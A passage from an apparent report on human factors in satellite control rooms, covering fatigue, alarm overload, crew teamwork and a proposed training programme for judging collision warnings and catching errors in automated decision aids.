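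Satellite controllers reportedly have a mostly uneventful job. They may spend a whole shift on routine contacts with the satellite, often in windowless rooms, and must then respond correctly when an alarm sounds. Nobody seems to have measured how often this leads them to accept bad advice. In a survey of Predator drone pilots, who also control their craft from a distance, 92% reported moderate to total boredom.

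*Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper by Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues from the research organisation MITRE and elsewhere, applies research on air traffic controllers to the same problem. People who sleep at night are least alert at roughly three to five in the morning and again in the afternoon. Attention also declines the longer someone does the same task, and monotonous or partly automated work is more mentally tiring than intense work. Stilwell and colleagues expect complacency to become a new risk as controllers move from making decisions themselves (in the loop) to supervising automation (on the loop).

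Heinrich and colleagues cite a 30% increase in human-error incidents on night shifts compared with morning shifts. They also list famous accidents that began at night, including Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, but such a list is weak evidence of how much more dangerous nights are. The sleep-deprived students in Berlin checked their decision aid more carefully but responded more slowly, which could be harmful when a controller is close to her commitment point.

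The evidence on alarms comes from industry. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a Texaco refinery in Wales in 1994, operators faced 275 alarms, and the system marked 87% of them as high priority. An industry guideline recommends giving only 5% of alarms the highest priority. ESA's filter already does something similar for satellites.

Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), argue that satellite operators have not systematically adopted crew resource management, the airlines' training in teamwork. In one example, a tired senior analyst misjudges a late collision warning, and a junior colleague checks the path and prompts a manoeuvre in time. They present this as a real case but give no date, operator or source, so it is better read as an illustration.

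Stilwell and colleagues found no common worldwide standards for the human side of satellite operations. The United Nations' guidelines for space activities don't set common standards for managing fatigue, and the main international guidelines on debris don't discuss operators. European space standards do cover training and fatigue. Armed forces have systems for keeping operators trained and rested, but commercial companies may lack the resources to copy them. The paper calls for a worldwide standard on fatigue, a shared curriculum, and a shared collection of anonymous safety data.

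These proposals are reasonable, but Stilwell and colleagues overstate their case by attributing collisions to people who fail to coordinate. In 2009 the working satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite that nobody could steer. Better training would help controllers respond to such an object only if somebody had tracked it well enough to warn them.

### A training programme for controllers

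Nobody appears to have published a test of any part of the following programme on working satellite controllers. Its parts come from other fields or from the mathematics of conjunctions.

| Part | What controllers would practise | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Pc | Telling safe cases from poorly tracked ones | The formula is sound, but the teaching is untested |
| Working without the aid | Assessing a conjunction and planning a manoeuvre themselves | Borrowed from studies of pilots, doctors and plant operators |
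| Wrong recommendations | Catching each way in which the aid can fail | Borrowed from small experiments with engineering students |
| Working as a crew | Challenging a colleague, and agreeing a manoeuvre with another operator | Borrowed from airlines |
| Nights and storms | Handling several late warnings at once | Borrowed from research on shift work, but the exercise is untested |

For the first part, the instructor could show two conjunctions with the same collision probability of 1 in 500,000 and predicted miss of 500 m, but with an uncertainty of 131 m in one and 5 km in the other. Trainees would say which satellite is safer, how new tracking would probably change each figure, and whether they would move each satellite. Someone who looks only at the collision probability will treat the two cases alike. Later cases should include an operator who reports too small an uncertainty, so that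 trainees learn to ask where the figure came from.

Before they use the aid, trainees would work through recorded conjunctions by hand, from the first message to the final decision. Regular practice without the aid would also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which matters more as control room teams shrink and fewer colleagues remember how to do the work by hand.

The failures in the third part should match errors the software can make. It might discard a dangerous conjunction, calculate Pc from old data, forecast that a risk will fade when it won't, or recommend a manoeuvre that avoids the debris but crosses another satellite's new path. Trainers should cover each of these, since practice with one kind of failure did not protect the Berlin students against another. They should also mix in plenty of good recommendations.

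In the crew exercise, one controller would plan the manoeuvre while another looked for reasons against it. A third person could play the operator of the other satellite, who might be asleep, hold different data or have already started to move. The exercise should end with the two sides agreeing, as in NASA's procedure, which satellite will move and which will stay on its published path. The instructor could repeat the exercise, preferably unannounced, at four in the morning with three other warnings open.

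Shadow operations would produce good material for all of this, because trainers could replay the cases in which the machine and the controller disagreed.

A proper trial would be difficult for any company to run alone. The trial of an AI course outlined earlier needed about 180 operators, which is every controller in 36 control rooms the size of Eutelsat's, with five people in each. Companies would have to pool their results, which is a strong practical argument for the shared curriculum and safety data that Stilwell and colleagues propose.
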